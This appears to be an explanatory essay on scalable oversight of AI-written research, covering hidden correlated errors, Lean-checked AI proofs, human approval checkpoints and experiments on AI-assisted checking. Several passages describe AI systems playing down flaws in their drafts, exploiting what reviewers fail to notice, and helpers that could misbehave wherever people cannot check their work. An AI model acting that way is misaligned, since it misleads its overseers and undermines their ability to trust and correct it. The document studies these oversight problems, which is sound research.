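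The researchers expect human judgment on such questions to contain systematic errors. Agents trained on those judgments would repeat the errors, and reviewers with the same blind spots would approve them. This could happen without any agent sabotaging the research. The argument depends on the errors being harder to find than those in human research, and the paper's abstract gives four reasons to expect this.

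Of these, optimisation pressure is the best supported. Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't, as in the refunds and timetable example. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, so this is a difference of degree. The paper also says that many errors in current models' research are still relatively easy to catch.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. One example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Reviewers can learn to look for that mistake once they have seen it, but the paper also mentions subtler clues that they might never check. If people and AI systems make different mistakes, though, each may catch some of the other's, as EduPanel did with the meiosis video.

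The most serious of these concerns is that AI could make arguments that people cannot follow, but it is also the most speculative. Developers could refuse to rely on any argument that no person understands, though they would then reject some correct ones.

The remaining reason is that errors may be more strongly correlated in AI research than in human research, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If instead one assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and all ten papers are wrong if it is, the chance is at least 20%. Human researchers share assumptions too. Most 19th-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Using several different AI models might help, but less so if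 their training data is similar. The paper's introduction adds that the volume of AI research could make these correlations harder to spot.

Human work also contains errors. This is a good reply for much everyday work, where the useful comparison is with what people produced before. *Looks Fine to Me* doesn't show that AI-written code is worse in this respect, because the researchers planted the defects and didn't compare the agent's code with human code. Participants might have missed the same defects in a colleague's program.

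The paper on automated alignment accepts that human research contains errors, and notes that later experiments have usually corrected them. It argues that errors in safety research on very capable AI may not be corrected in time, since a mistaken assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Human-written assessments carry this risk too. The paper argues that AI-written ones would contain more hidden errors after review, but doesn't measure whether they do. It proposes ways to find out, such as having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them.

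## Where checking works: tests, proofs and help from AI

Defenders of human checking can reasonably reply to these experiments that a checker doesn't need to be as capable as whoever did the work, because judging something is often easier than making it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike pointed out that people can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and can choose a smartphone they could never build. He thought the principle held in many fields.

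Tests, proofs and help from AI let people supervise systems somewhat more capable than themselves, but Leike's warning that AI's abilities will outgrow human evaluation still applies. How soon that happens depends on the task.

### Claims that are easy or hard to check

Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of a Meta employee trying to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every possible group, and there are far too many groups to try. But if someone supplies a list of 300 names, a computer can check whether they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs.

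The opposite claim, that no such group exists, is much harder to confirm because there is no list to check. Many safety claims are similarly hard to confirm. A reviewer can test a report that a program mishandles refunds by entering a refund, but confirming that the program has no serious bugs requires ruling out everything else that could go wrong.

Checking is also hard when the evidence arrives late. A long-term plan can look sound for years before it fails, and Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good. He was more optimistic about AI safety research, which he considered easier to evaluate than to do. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he still held that view but acknowledged that such research often has no known right answers to compare it with, which makes his claim difficult to test. Researchers at the UK AI Security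 Institute expect human judgment to contain systematic errors in this kind of work.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the strongest case for the objection. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since 1979, and OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later. Fortnow called the result the most important in complexity so far that year.

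The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both add up the same products, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. A 20-by-20 table has more than two billion billion of these products. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids working them all out.

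VP is the class of polynomials that a computer can calculate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The determinant belongs to VP. VNP is a class that also contains the permanent, and the two classes are equal over ordinary numbers only if the permanent has a shortcut too. Anthropic's proof shows that for an n-by-n table the permanent needs at least about

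2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations, where c is a positive constant. Any fixed power n^k equals 2^(k × log n), and for large enough n the exponent in the first expression is bigger, whatever k is. No shortcut of the required kind exists. This is a negative claim, like the claim that Facebook has no group of 300 mutual friends, and nobody could have confirmed it by trying out possible shortcuts.

A proof makes such a claim checkable. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A Lean proof defines its terms in a formal language, states the theorem and gives the argument step by step. Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. Sounding convincing therefore doesn't help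 an AI system get a proof accepted.

People still have to check that the theorem in the Lean file is the one they care about. Lean cannot check whether the file leaves out an assumption or uses a different definition from the paper's, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. For example, the theorem allows a calculation to reuse intermediate results any number of times. If the formal definition allowed each result to be used only once, Lean could accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem. A mathematician would have to catch this, but would need to read only the theorem and the definitions it relies on, which are usually a small part of the code.

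Experts already rely on this division of labour. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to do the same, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool on it. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked for years on a problem that OpenAI's model solved. He wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had yet to digest the proof but presumed it was correct because it supposedly had a Lean version.

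Mathematicians can now accept a proof as correct before they understand it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that the proof had a Lean certificate before almost anyone understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and needed weeks of study before she could explain the proof to colleagues. Some of the other results had no Lean certificate, and one, about the Hodge conjecture, was retracted because of a sign error.

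So people can safely accept some arguments they cannot follow, which weakens one of the most serious worries about AI research. But this worked because mathematicians can define a permanent exactly. Nobody can yet write a formal definition of a harmless action or a good economic policy for Lean to use.

Software tests are more widely useful than proofs, but they cover only the inputs developers try. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Developers test a few, and errors elsewhere get through, as the silent defects did in *Looks Fine to Me*. A proof about a program can cover every input, but as in mathematics, the formal statement being proved may leave out something important. If the formal description of a billing program doesn't mention refunds, a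 program that ignores them can satisfy it.

### Human approval at a few points

In work that nobody can fully test or prove, people can at least concentrate on the decisions that matter most. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tried this with AI agents that carried out social science studies from start to finish, comparing two versions that used the same AI model. In one, the agents did everything. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and publication.

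The main experiment had 100 runs of each version. Three experts, who were not told which version they were looking at, judged whether each study was feasible, whether its method could support a causal claim, and whether its text matched its results. They found critical failures in 72% of the runs without human approval and 16% of the runs with it.

Another 80 runs separated the effect of the people from the effect of the fixed code:

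| Failure rate | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

Human approval seems to have helped, but less than the fixed code did. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the difference between 20% and 35% is only three runs.

The researchers counted a run as a success if the person found a serious flaw and refused to approve publication. In one case, a study compared rural people who gained health insurance with city dwellers who did not. A statistical test showed that the two groups were diverging before the insurance began, so the comparison couldn't show the effect of the insurance. In its early drafts, the AI played this down, and the person rejected the study.

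This rule makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from being published. It is a weaker measure of how good the research was, since a person who found a flaw in every study and rejected them all would have a failure rate of zero. The experts' ratings of the causal methods measure quality better. By those ratings, 35% of the runs with human approval fell short, compared with 69% of the others. The experts may also have been able to tell which version they were judging when a record ended in a refusal.

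### Asking an AI to help

People can also use AI to check AI. For example, one model writes a program and a second looks for faults, reporting any it finds in a form that a person can test, such as an input that produces the wrong result. The person tries the input and then decides whether to accept the program. A model can also split a long answer into separate claims for a person to look up. In a method called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them.

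To test whether such help works, researchers need to know the right answers when the participants don't. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. It uses tasks that specialists can do but neither the model nor unaided participants can do reliably. The participants try to answer well with the model's help, and the experimenters compare their answers with the specialists' or with a reliable answer key.

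The experiment used two kinds of four-option multiple-choice question. One kind came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about a 5,000-word story, which was too long to read in the five minutes participants had. Participants could chat freely with the model.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
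| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Expert estimate | 90% | 94% |

The pairs did better than either partner alone. This early result is encouraging, but it came from only four people per task, after the researchers had excluded one person from each group who did better than the model without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which wouldn't be possible for someone supervising a system on an unsolved problem. Even when the group's combined confidence in an answer to an exam question was 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

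A person and an AI model can score higher together than either would alone, even if neither checks the other's work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 exam questions and guesses the other 60, getting 55 right in total. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model's answers to the other 60, the pair gets 76 right without the person catching any of the model's mistakes. If the model were much better, the person would add almost nothing to the score.

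In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and concluded that this strategy probably explains part of the success on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern is suggestive, but people may simply ask more about harder questions. The story questions showed no such pattern. Participants couldn't already know those answers, and one of their methods was to ask the model for a quotation and find it in the story. The story result is therefore better evidence that people can use a model's help to check its answers.

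Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, with difficult two-option questions. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, which alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

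In the main experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. The 106 participants each answered 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. One group also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into. That group got 73% of the questions right, and the other group got 74%. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer, so about 1,700 hours of research did not improve on that score.

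Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong, though confidence rose more when they were right. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer. These were simple kinds of help for people without specialist knowledge, and Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about more elaborate methods, such as longer debates.

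### Evidence helps more than verdicts

A Google DeepMind study had more success by asking people to judge only the cases where the AI was unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system judge whether 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI searched the web, judged each sentence up to 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of its judgments that matched that verdict.

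The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority verdict of several people was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were correct 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. A short debate between two AI arguments made no clear difference. Only search results with selected quotations produced a significant improvement. They raised accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI's own verdict was right, and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Participants in the 2022 experiment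 had similarly found quotations useful because they could read them and reach their own conclusions.

With this help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, leaving about 167 wrong verdicts, compared with about 236 for the AI alone. Practice may explain some of the gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, more experienced people got no further benefit from the quotations, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI still helped.

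The gain also depends on people being right where the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a follow-up with a wider range of tasks, people were right and the AI was wrong in only 8.9% of cases. So a perfect method for choosing between the two verdicts could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, and the simple combination added 0.4 points.

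### Checking the helper

If people need an AI helper to check a system's work, they also need a way to check the helper. A second helper could do that, but then someone would have to check the second helper, and so on.

Leike replies in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that each helper's job can be easier to judge than the work it helps with. People first train a helper on tasks they can judge alone, such as deciding whether a reported bug is real. With its help, they can judge harder work, such as a whole codebase, and train a more capable helper on that. The chain can end with a report simple enough for a person to check. Similarly, people can trust a long proof in Lean, a proof assistant, if they trust its checking program and read the theorem.

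The evidence that AI helps people check work outside mathematics is mixed. Leike described an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written criticisms. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he reported on critic models that OpenAI had trained with bugs inserted by people. The critics became better at finding such bugs, but when people used them to judge whether programs were correct, their accuracy improved too little to distinguish from chance. Those people couldn't run the code, which would have been the easiest way to test a critic's report.

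Researchers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. In an experiment with school maths problems, one model was trained to give correct solutions and another to give convincing wrong ones, while a smaller model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the work more accurately and took less time. When researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions. However, the clearer model solved fewer problems than it could have.

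Even if everything a helper reports is correct, it may miss something, and checking its reports won't reveal what it missed. Leike proposed measuring this by planting flaws in a system's work and comparing how many of them people find with and without the helper. The result depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones. He also worried that a helper might learn to tell which tasks people could check and do anything at all on the others. He said he didn't know how to prevent that.
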